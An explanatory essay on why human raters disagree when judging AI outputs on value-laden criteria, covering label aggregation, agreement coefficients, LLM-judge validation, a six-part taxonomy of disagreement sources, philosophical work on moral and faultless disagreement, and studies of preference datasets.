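# Why Human Raters Disagree in Value-Laden AI Evaluation

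## How human ratings become AI evaluation results

Developers and researchers test AI systems partly by asking people, called raters or annotators, to judge what the systems produce. Some judgements leave little room for dispute, such as whether a program runs or crashes. Evaluation is value-laden when the standard rests partly on moral, cultural or personal views, as it does when raters judge whether an answer is harmful, offensive, fair or suited to a culture. Raters often disagree on these judgements. Researchers usually merge the ratings into a gold label, the single answer that counts as correct for an item. They then use gold labels to score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, and to measure the accuracy of LLM judges, which are large language models that rate AI outputs in place of people.

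Suppose a woman can no longer look after her father, who has dementia and once made her promise never to put him in a care home. She asks a chatbot whether she may tell him that they are going on a short holiday when she is really taking him to a care home. The chatbot replies that a kind lie is justified and suggests some wording. A team building a benchmark wants to know whether the reply is harmful.

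### From one reply to a score

The team first writes a criterion, such as "Does this reply encourage harm?", and allows two answers, "harmful" and "fine". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe rating using the same parts: an output, instructions for rating it and a set of permitted answers. Raters can disagree because they interpret the criterion differently. One rater takes harm to mean danger to the father's health and sees none, while another counts the deception of a vulnerable man as harm in itself. The team could add "count deception as harm" to the guidelines, and raters would probably agree more often, but only because the team had settled the dispute before any rater saw the reply.

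The ratings come from a group of people called the rater pool, often crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that most crowd workers are fairly young, and that older adults can hold distinct views on ageing. A pool with hardly anyone over seventy will not show what people of the father's generation think of the reply. The number of raters per item also matters, because disagreement can only appear when at least two people rate the same item. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), major public preference datasets, which record which of several AI answers people prefer, either use one rater per item or merge the ratings into one label.

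People then give their ratings. Some of the variation at this stage is noise from slips and lapses of attention, which produce answers the rater would not stand by. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Variation can also arise when a careful rater finds both answers reasonable but has to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues write the whole process as O = F(Eθ\*). Here θ\* is the share of raters who would, on careful thought, stand by each possible set of answers ("harmful" only, "fine" only, or both). E gives the probabilities that a slip turns one set into another, F describes how people who accept more than one answer pick the one they report, and O is what the team sees.

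A hypothetical example shows how F can affect the results. Of 100 raters, 30 accept only "harmful", 30 accept only "fine", 40 think either answer is defensible, and nobody slips. If three quarters of the undecided raters give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, the count is 40 "harmful" to 60 "fine". If three quarters of them prefer to err on the side of caution, it is 60 to 40, even though nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. The team can't infer the raters' opinions from the count, because it would also see 40 to 60 if all 100 raters held firm views, 40 for "harmful" and 60 for "fine". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, researchers can recover the underlying views only when the permitted answers cover every combination a rater might find reasonable. For a yes/no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough, provided the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever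 both answers seem reasonable.

The team then combines the ratings into one, a step known as aggregation. If three of five raters chose "harmful" for the care-home reply, a majority vote makes the gold label "harmful", just as if all five had chosen it. Averaging can also hide disagreement. On a five-point scale, five raters who all give a 3 have the same mean as five who give 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Some teams ask an expert to adjudicate, which replaces the split with one person's view. Others have the raters talk until they agree. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modernizing Ground Truth* that when a team does not document how the raters resolved their differences, these discussions can amount to forced consensus and remove defensible readings from the data.

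Majority labels can also contradict one another. Davani and colleagues describe two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. Most of one group find the phrase offensive and most of the other do not, so similar sentences get opposite labels. The same could happen to two nearly identical replies about care homes.

The last step is to calculate the percentage of replies with the gold label "fine". If 900 of a model's 1,000 replies have that label, the model is 90% harmless by this benchmark. The reply about the father counts as one full failure, the same as a reply that all five raters condemned, and a reader can't identify it from the score. This matters more when each reply has fewer ratings. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions to allow or suppress an output based on one rating differed from the whole simulated population's decision on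 30% of items. Using different raters or another counting rule can also change which model ranks first.

### What an agreement coefficient measures

Before they merge the ratings, careful teams report how far the raters agreed. The simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It flatters the raters, because two people who answered at random would also coincide now and then. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The best known for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, defines as

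κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance.

Suppose two raters, A and B, each label the same 100 replies. Both say "harmful" on 20 and both say "fine" on 50, so raw agreement is 70%. On 15 replies only A says "harmful", and on another 15 only B does. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement, Pₑ, by multiplying the two raters' shares for each category and adding the products. Each rater said "harmful" on 35 replies and "fine" on 65, so Pₑ is 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65, or 54.5%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34, which means the raters' agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance to perfect.

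The same 70% can yield quite different kappas:

| 100 replies | Both "harmful" | Both "fine" | Only A "harmful" | Only B "harmful" | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even splits | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 54.5% | 0.34 |
| A stricter than B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.40 |
| Harm is rare | 2 | 68 | 15 | 15 | 71.8% | −0.06 |

The middle row could come from two raters who would rank all 100 replies identically from worst to mildest, with A calling the worst 50 harmful and B only the worst 20. They disagree only about where to draw the line, and if they drew it in the same place, kappa would be 1. Their constant difference in strictness lowers it to 0.40. That is slightly above the value for two raters whose disagreements run both ways, because raters who use "harmful" at different rates are expected to agree less often by chance. For this reason, *Inter-rater reliability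 of a national acute stroke register* warns that a systematic difference between raters may inflate kappa. The bottom row illustrates the kappa paradox. When raters call nearly every reply "fine", chance agreement is so high that kappa is around zero even though raw agreement is respectable.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with items that some raters skipped, and with scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. The intraclass correlation (ICC), used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items.

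The ICC can help show whether one rater is stricter than another because it comes in two versions. A constant gap between raters lowers the absolute-agreement ICC but does not affect the consistency ICC. If one rater scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the consistency ICC is 1 and the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.77. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both and treating a higher consistency value as a sign of systematic bias. Alpha offers no such check, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists as its drawback that it does not separate systematic bias from random effects.

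Real panels do show such gaps. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy* (2026), two experts scored the chatbot's exercise programmes on 20 points of comparison. They gave identical scores on 13, and one expert was on average 0.40 points more generous. The absolute-agreement ICC was still 0.84, which counts as "good", though with so few ratings the plausible range ran from 0.52 to 0.94. The difference in leniency was visible only when the two experts' averages were compared. Whether such a gap matters depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this point about attractiveness ratings, where a gap does little damage if researchers only want the top and bottom of a ranking but a good deal if they apply an absolute cut-off. A benchmark that reports "10% harmful" applies such a cut-off, so its result can depend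 on how lenient its raters are.

An agreement coefficient measures how much raters disagree, but not why. Two raters with a kappa of 0.34 may, for example, have misread the question, come from different professions or hold opposed moral views. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined three datasets in which people had labelled the emotions in texts. They found overlapping categories, annotators who applied labels more broadly than others, and abstentions that looked like disagreement. They concluded that similar overall agreement figures can arise from quite different processes.

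High agreement needs the same caution. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a team that defines student engagement as raising hands. Its raters will agree closely, but they will all miss the quiet pupil who is paying attention. They therefore want researchers to use agreement coefficients to find where raters disagree, not as a pass mark such as "kappa above 0.8". That seems especially right for value-laden criteria, where the quickest way to get a high kappa is often to ask a narrower question.

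### The same labels as a test for an LLM judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many teams collect them only for a small sample. They check an LLM judge against the gold labels in that sample, then let the judge rate everything else. The gold label for the care-home reply is "harmful" because three of the five raters chose it. A judge that returns "fine" counts as wrong, even though the other two raters gave the same answer.

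The usual safeguard is to check whether the judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable dynamics in AI, did this with 90 model responses, each checked by two people for a particular violation. The judge matched individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the paired raters matched each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold or abandon a position under attack, also found that the judge and humans performed similarly, but agreement was much lower. On 30 shared items, kappa was 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and humans, and 0.395 between the humans themselves. The paper attributes the low agreement mainly to ambiguous borderline cases rather than a faulty judge, which is plausible because most of the disagreement was between neighbouring labels.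 Even so, performing as well as a human on this test only means matching two people who often disagreed.

A single agreement coefficient for a whole dataset can mislead because it conceals how much agreement varies from item to item. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-analysed three datasets from software engineering, where the questions are far from moral ones but agreement is calculated the same way. In one dataset, six people had rated 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change to the code) from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score for how well a message explained the reason for the change on only 21% of messages. On nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

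The standard test also favors the judge, because it scores the judge against the panel's median, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, but compares human raters with one another. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and scored that person against the median of the rest. On this fairer test, the best judge from each of the three original studies fell below the human level overall. Part of some judges' apparent advantage over people on contested items came from how the items were selected, since choosing items because a panel disagreed on them makes that panel's agreement look poor. For one measure of code summaries, a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

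Forced choice adds a further distortion. If the 40 of 100 raters who find both answers defensible mostly tick "fine", a judge with exactly the same spread of defensible answers will look inaccurate if it tends to output "harmful" when both fit. A judge that matches the raters' views less well but favors "fine" in those cases, as they do, can score higher. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, by Guerdan and colleagues, tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. In the worst case, standard validation picked a judge that performed 31% worse than the one chosen by letting raters mark every reasonable answer.

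### From error to information

The gold label rests on an older view that each item has one correct answer and raters who depart from it are mistaken. Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical model gave this view a precise form. As Xu and Jurgens describe it, the model assumes a hidden true label for every item and estimates each rater's error rate from the pattern of answers. This works well when raters disagree because of careless mistakes. But applied to the care-home reply, the model would treat a rater who consistently objects to deception as unreliable if most other raters do not object.

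*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, traces how researchers came to doubt this. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied a task that seems far less subjective, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it. Plank proposed a neutral name for such disagreement, "human label variation". Perspectivists go further and argue that researchers should preserve divergent opinions instead of merging them.

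By August 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) had described the treatment of disagreement as signal in subjective tasks as "now established". That is fair among researchers who study disagreement, but practice is more mixed. Xu and Jurgens find that the methods in their survey have moved from predicting one consensus label towards predicting the answers of individual raters, the answers of groups, and whole distributions of answers, but that annotation still often relies on a majority vote. MBZUAI's *When disagreement becomes a signal for AI models* (2026), an article from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, also describes the majority vote as standard, and reports on measures that score a model by how closely its output matches the spread of human answers. Such a measure would keep the care-home reply's split of 60% "harmful" and 40% "fine".

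Öhman and colleagues observe that vote shares preserve how often raters chose each label but lose the patterns tied to individual raters. Among five raters, a 60–40 split looks the same whether the two dissenters were the only ones who had cared for a parent with dementia or were simply at the end of a long shift. Xu and Jurgens describe this as a weakness in the field's data, because recorded disagreement may mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue, and researchers have rarely designed rating tasks to tell them apart.

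## Six reasons why raters disagree, and how to tell them apart

Suppose ten people rate the chatbot's reply about the care home, and six choose "harmful" while four choose "fine". The split could come from noise or from at least six sources of real disagreement. Most of these causes have different remedies, so a team can look for the cause by asking what would make the split disappear.

The simplest explanation is noise. On this account, the four who chose "fine" were tired and clicked the first answer on the screen, and they would correct it if they looked again carefully. But a changed answer does not prove that the first one was a mistake. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the reasons why people disagree about toxic online comments, points out that raters' beliefs change over time and that one rater may waver over a borderline comment. So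 an answer counts as noise only if the rater looks again and calls it a mistake.

Ambiguity arises when raters can read the item, the question or the criterion in more than one way. Six raters count deceiving the father as harm, while four consider only danger to his health. A clearer question removes this kind of disagreement.

Expertise covers differences in knowledge, training or professional method. Perhaps the six have worked in dementia care and seen how residents react when they discover such a lie, and the four have not. Giving the four the missing facts or training would then change their minds. Knowing more does not guarantee a better label, though. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe a sentence about the first physician to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked the relationship as causal because they knew it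 was, while crowd workers marked no relation, which was closer to what the sentence stated.

Stakeholder position means where raters stand socially and what the output means for people like them. Here the six are over seventy and picture themselves as the father, while the four are looking after a parent. A different rater group, such as ten carers, might agree almost completely. That would show that the result depends on who was asked, but it wouldn't resolve the disagreement between carers and older people. Position is easy to confuse with expertise, because living through something also teaches people facts about it. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics. The cause is expertise if the academics would change their labels once somebody explained the slang, and more likely position if they would understand every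 word and still differ.

Taste is disagreement over personal liking, and neither side need think the other mistaken. It shouldn't affect answers to a question about harm, but it can. Six raters mark the reply down because they find the chatbot's soothing tone cloying, while four find it warm. Moral conflict occurs when raters share the facts and the question but hold different values. Six think it is wrong for a daughter to trick her father out of a promise, while four think sparing him distress matters more. People do change their minds about tone and about lying, but none of the listed remedies removes either kind of disagreement, because the raters haven't overlooked anything that a team could supply.

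The last reason is power asymmetry, which is unequal control over the question, the permitted answers and whose rating counts. Suppose ten raters all think a reply is harmful, but four have noticed that the company paying them rejects work from people who often choose "harmful", so they choose "fine". The ratings then split six to four, but if the raters could answer without penalty, all ten would choose "harmful".

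### What the published taxonomies cover

Several researchers in natural language processing have listed causes of rater disagreement. Aroyo and Welty based their list on a triangle from Ogden and Richards's 1923 book on meaning. The triangle connects a sign, the thing it refers to and the person who interprets it. In a rating task, the sign is the item, the possible referents are the available labels, and the interpreter is the rater. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls these corners input, task and annotator.

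Aroyo and Welty compute scores for each corner. They class a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and does not generally agree with any other worker, and they report that their worker measures identify poor workers with more than 90% effectiveness. This is a sensible way to filter spam in medical labelling, which was their task. On value-laden items, it has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's model: it could exclude the only rater over seventy because that rater's views differ from everyone else's.

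In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) name three sources of disagreement: differences between individuals, features of the item, and context, by which they mean conditions at the moment of rating, such as the rater's mood or a lapse of attention. They assume that the task itself is "properly defined, designed, and carried out". This simplification is reasonable for an argument about how to score models, but it excludes the wording of the question, and the person who wrote it, as possible sources of disagreement.

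Zhang and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement about toxicity into four broad groups: differences among raters, problems with the comment, unclear task descriptions, and randomness. They also separate reducible disagreement, which shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which does not. This comes close to sorting causes by their remedies. Their treatment of stakeholder position is less convincing, because they discuss the effects of nationality, race and personal experience mainly as a difficulty in finding "subject matter experts". Better recruitment may not resolve this kind of disagreement, since carers and people in their eighties may both be the right raters and still disagree.

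Xu and Jurgens offer the most detailed scheme. They divide the causes of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, mark each as systematic or random, and split annotator factors into individual traits, group identities and inconsistent behaviour. The individual traits explicitly include moral values, but expertise has no clear place in the scheme. For example, one study found that untrained people did no better than chance at telling text by the language model GPT-3 from human writing. Xu and Jurgens list this finding under inconsistent behaviour, although those people may have been consistent and not known what to look for.

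Khurana and colleagues make a simpler distinction, between ambiguous and polyphonic inputs. An input is ambiguous when raters lack information they need to interpret it, as with a threat to "take out" someone whom the writer calls by a word that could mean a woman or a female dog. It is polyphonic when its meaning is clear but several perspectives on it are valid. For example, everyone understands "I hate boomers", but people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. A model should set out the possible readings of an ambiguous input and the different perspectives on a polyphonic one. They examined the experimental set-ups of 64 papers and found that researchers still rarely study this distinction.

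The table compares these schemes with the six sources. "Merged" means that a scheme groups the source with others in a wider category.

| Taxonomy | Ambiguity | Taste | Expertise | Stakeholder position | Moral conflict | Power asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and Welty | Separate | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Touched on |
| Basile and colleagues | Item only | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Absent |
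| Zhang and colleagues | Separate | Merged | Separate | Merged with expertise | Merged | Touched on |
| Xu and Jurgens | Separate | Merged | Merged | Separate | Named | Touched on |
| Khurana and colleagues | Separate | Merged | Merged | Merged | Merged | Absent |

All five recognise ambiguity, but none has a category for power. Xu and Jurgens mention poor working conditions and raters who choose labels to maximise their pay. Zhang and colleagues mention workers who misstate where they live to get better rates, and workers who cannot ask the client what an instruction means. But both papers treat these as faults in the rater or the task, and leave out the unequal relationship that connects them. Several of these researchers worry that majority labels override those of minorities, but they treat this as damage done when a team merges the ratings. Power can also affect what raters are willing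 to answer before any merging happens.

### When a clearer question settles nothing

Rewording a question to test for ambiguity can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also impose one side's answer to a moral dispute, as the guideline "count deception as harm" would. The new count looks the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one happened.

A tight definition can also fail to capture what it is meant to measure, as when a team counts only raised hands as engagement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a case in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by type of violence and concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers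 would have chosen.

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains why some words resist definition. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and each team's supporters sincerely call their own side "the champions". They all admire the same original way of playing but weight its features differently. Each side has respectable arguments, and no general principle can decide between them.

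Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept. It must express approval of an achievement that has several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and the concept must be open to change in unforeseen circumstances. Users must also know that others contest their use. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a muddle in which people use one word for two things. Everyone must trace the concept to a shared exemplar, and competition between the rival uses must plausibly help sustain the original achievement. Examples include art, democracy and social justice. Some people take social justice to mean that individuals get what they merit, and others take it to mean that everyone who cooperates gets a decent life.

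"Fair" therefore fits Gallie's account well. When raters judge whether an AI system has divided a bonus fairly, some may go by merit and others by need, and no wording will satisfy both groups. "Harmful" fits less well, since it names no achievement and has no obvious exemplar. The usual rating set-up also tends not to meet Gallie's fifth condition, because raters who work through items alone never see the rival use and may not know that they are taking sides.

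A dispute over how to use a word can be a real dispute. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who taste the same chilli. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it is not spicy at all. They agree on how it tastes, and both statements may be true if each has a different threshold in mind. But they disagree about where the threshold should be, which matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish "spicy". Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people argue about how to use a word by using it.

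"Harmful" works like "spicy" here, because the label can lead a developer to suppress replies of that kind. A better test is therefore to avoid the word. The team asks the ten raters whether the reply encourages the daughter to deceive her father, and whether it endangers his health. Suppose all ten agree that it encourages deception but doesn't endanger his health. If they then have nothing left to disagree about, the original split came from ambiguity. If they still disagree about whether a chatbot should give such advice, the split came from a moral conflict.

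Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about value. People can negotiate a word's use when no values are at stake, and they can disagree about values while using words the same way. Whether raters use "harmful" the same way therefore does not by itself settle whether they disagree morally.

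Law shows how easily the two are confused. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, studied two human-rights lawyers who marked the facts that mattered in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. Their taxonomy places normative uncertainty, where several legal interpretations could justify an outcome, under "genuine ambiguity" in the text. They also note that the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights kept its language abstract so that it could be adapted to many situations. A clearer question would not remove that uncertainty, because removing it would amount to rewriting the convention.

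### Are taste and moral conflict the same thing?

Nothing removes either a disagreement over taste or a moral conflict. A sceptic may therefore conclude that the two are the same source of disagreement, and that "lying to him is wrong" is a grander way of saying "I don't like it".

The philosophical debate starts from an intuition about taste. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) imagines that Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the reverse. Both know the work well, and neither seems to have made a mistake. Kölbel calls this a faultless disagreement, in which one person believes something, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. One argument seems to show that this is impossible. Either Matisse is better or he is not, so either Olivia or Felicity believes something untrue, and believing something untrue is a mistake.

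One response is to accept the argument and hold that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Another is to deny that they disagree, because each is only reporting a preference. Kölbel objects that people distinguish between making a judgment and reporting a preference. Someone who comes to think less of Matisse may say "I was wrong about him" even though it is still true that they used to prefer him. Kölbel instead proposes that truth is relative to a perspective, so people are mistaken only when they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective. Everyone's perspective must give the same answer about the number of chairs in a room, but perspectives can differ on whether sardines are tasty.

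These positions lead to different readings of a benchmark. If raters who choose "harmful" are only reporting a preference, a six-to-four split measures opinion, and neither side is wrong. If there is a fact about harm, the votes are evidence about it, though perhaps poor evidence. On Kölbel's view, both labels can be correct for the people who gave them, so anyone reporting a model's score needs to say whose perspective it uses.

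The sceptic can point out that Kölbel lists moral value, along with aesthetic and culinary value, as an area where disagreement may be faultless. Moral realists reject the comparison. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, defines them as people who hold that moral judgements purport to report facts rather than just express tastes or preferences, and that some of these judgements are true. Persistent moral disagreement does not settle the matter, since philosophers have used it to argue both for and against realism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Disagreement*).

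Opponents of moral realism argue that if there were moral facts, people would not disagree as they do. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, examines the common reply that these disagreements have some other explanation. The disputants may, for instance, share the same moral values. This reply reclassifies a moral conflict as another of the six sources. The dissertation rejects two such explanations, but when interpreting ratings, it is still sensible to check whether raters are answering the same question and agree on the facts before calling their disagreement moral.

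Realists are also committed to less than the sceptic supposes. Enoch points out in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that realists claim only that some moral truths are objective. A realist could therefore think that the care-home case has no single right answer. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of fault, reaching a belief in a faulty way and holding a false belief.

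*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* counts a disagreement as faultless only if nobody holds a false belief and nobody made a mistake in forming their belief. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues for a weaker version that realists can accept, which requires only that people formed their beliefs without fault. Kölbel finds such a position puzzling because it is hard to see how a flawless method could lead someone to a falsehood. A rating team can do its work without solving this puzzle. It can check whether raters read the reply carefully and knew the facts, but it has no independent way to look up the moral truth, and agreement among six raters out of ten does not establish it.

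So the team can distinguish taste from moral conflict by how raters hold their views, and should not rely on a theory of what morality is. Kölbel observes that people who disagree about sardines do not take this as a sign that someone is wrong and that they should look into it further. People usually do take it that way when they disagree about tricking a confused parent. The team can ask each rater whether someone who gave the other answer would be making a mistake. Some raters will say no even about the lie, and the sceptic is right about those raters.

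Differences in taste and moral conflicts also call for different responses. A developer can accommodate taste by letting each user choose a warmer or plainer tone. Letting the daughter choose whether the chatbot approves of lying doesn't resolve the moral conflict, because the result also affects her father.

### Mixed cases

A second objection is that real disagreements rarely have one cause, so a single label misleads. The published taxonomies support this objection. Zhang and colleagues draw their causes as overlapping ovals, and Xu and Jurgens note that the same text can be ambiguous under one task and clear under another. In Khurana and colleagues' example, "Wow, they are such a great community", raters may disagree about whether the writer is being sarcastic, and those who see sarcasm may disagree about how serious the insult is.

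Some individual ratings are hard to attribute to one reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a sports fan who might mark an insult to a favourite team as toxic but let a similar insult to a rival pass. The difference could come from stakeholder position, since the fan belongs to the insulted side. But if the fan saw both comments together and was embarrassed by the difference, it would be closer to noise.

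When a split has several causes, they can also offset each other. Suppose that one of the six raters who chose "harmful" had misread the reply, rereads it and switches to "fine". The count is now five to five, so correcting a slip has made the raters look more divided. The team then rewords the question to ask about harm on balance, counting distress as well as injury, and three raters who had considered only injury move to "harmful", making the count eight to two. The remaining two know everything the others know and still think that the father's comfort outweighs the promise. The original six-to-four split therefore combined one misreading of the reply, three misreadings of the question and a moral disagreement.

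The order of the remedies can also matter. Suppose a rater chose "harmful" because she expects the father to be distressed and counts distress as harm. She would switch to "fine" if she learned that he would not be distressed, or if the question covered only physical injury. The team will therefore credit whichever remedy it tries first. Testing cannot show whether her prediction or her definition of harm was the real reason for her answer, because the answer depended on both.

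The objection therefore rules out only the practice of labeling a whole item "ambiguous" or "subjective", and the six sources are still useful. A team can attach them to the reasons that individual raters give, allow more than one per rater, and report how many answers each remedy changed. This takes more work, and most datasets contain only the votes, without the raters' reasons. But any diagnosis based on votes alone has the same problem, including the common conclusion that a task is "just subjective".

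### Why power is different

Power affects what raters are free to report and who decides how much their reports count, while the other five sources of disagreement affect how raters understand or judge the reply. Power can therefore lead raters to report the same judgment even when none of them sincerely holds it.

The two raters in the earlier example agreed on 70 of 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.34. Suppose their client starts rejecting any rating that differs from its own label. Both raters learn to guess what the client wants, and they make the same guesses. Kappa can then rise to 1 even if neither rater has changed their opinion of any reply. An agreement coefficient cannot detect this because it is calculated only from the ratings, which may differ from the raters' opinions.

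Unlike the other remedies, the remedy for power can therefore reduce agreement. Clarifying the question or supplying a missing fact brings raters closer when that is what divided them. Letting raters answer without penalty may also bring them closer, as it did for the ten who all privately thought the reply harmful, but it may instead split a unanimous "fine" into six and four. A team that judges its guidelines and payment rules by whether agreement rises will mistake that split for a failure.

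Guidelines can also make raters report judgments they don't hold, though less crudely than fear of losing pay does. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines reduce disagreement but do not improve quality, because they force people into choices "they may not actually think are valid", which they call "perfuming the agreement scores". One set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital counts as stating that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, including those who can see that she has left. Aroyo and Welty present this as a flaw in how people write guidelines, but it is also a case of guideline writers deciding what annotators may report.

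Someone has to write the question, because if each rater answered a different one, the benchmark would measure nothing. *Position*, by Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, argues that every ground truth, or set of gold labels, is made by people, and that the choices behind it often go unreported. On that view, unequal control over the question becomes a problem only when raters cannot object to the question or readers of the score cannot find out who chose it.

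Some paid raters click at random, so removing every check and penalty would add noise. Checks do less damage if they test attention rather than opinions. For example, a client can ask whether the daughter in the story had made a promise and refuse to pay raters who plainly haven't read it, without comparing their views of the lie with anyone else's. To find out whether fear is shaping the answers, the client can have the same people rate some replies again anonymously, with pay guaranteed and an option to reject the question. Interviews with annotation workers can reveal pressures that this second round would miss, such as the belief that no answer is really anonymous.

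## Studies that classify disagreements one by one

Most datasets contain only votes, so some researchers have reviewed disputed items and assigned a cause to each. The causes they find and the quality of the evidence both vary a good deal with the task.

### Length, layout and vague prompts

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which people judged pairs of chatbot answers to the same prompt. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Four people compared each pair, chose the better answer or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five people per pair scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out preferences from the scores, counting a one-point gap as slight and anything larger as significant. This required each person's ratings, but HelpSteer2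 originally provided only mean scores, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* notes.

A pair of answers counts as diverging if its raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater on each side had a significant preference. These differences between the datasets may only reflect their different rating scales.

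The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
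| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |

Each column adds up to more than 160% because many pairs had several causes. The refusal rows also overlap, since two cover the reason for a refusal and two cover whether one answer or both were refusals. The coders often disagreed with each other. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

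In a typical disagreement over verbosity, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Another disagreement involved an underspecified prompt, in which a user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's strengths, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input.

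In HelpSteer2, verbosity, format and vague prompts each caused far more disagreements than refusals did. The difference was smaller in MultiPref, where raters disagreed over two refusals as often as they disagreed over format. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's Harmless dataset, which probably explains why refusals come up so often.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues group verbosity, format, complexity and aesthetic taste under "response style", where they think personal taste matters more than content. If they are right, taste is the main source of disagreement in general preference data. Taste clearly seems to be the cause when raters disagree about a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Disagreements about complexity may instead come from ambiguity, since two raters may agree that a physicist and a schoolchild need different explanations of Schrödinger's cat but guess differently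 about who is asking. Length is also less clear, because a rater who chooses the 53-word answer may like short answers or may assume that the user wants a quick one. Telling raters more about the user would help separate taste from ambiguity.

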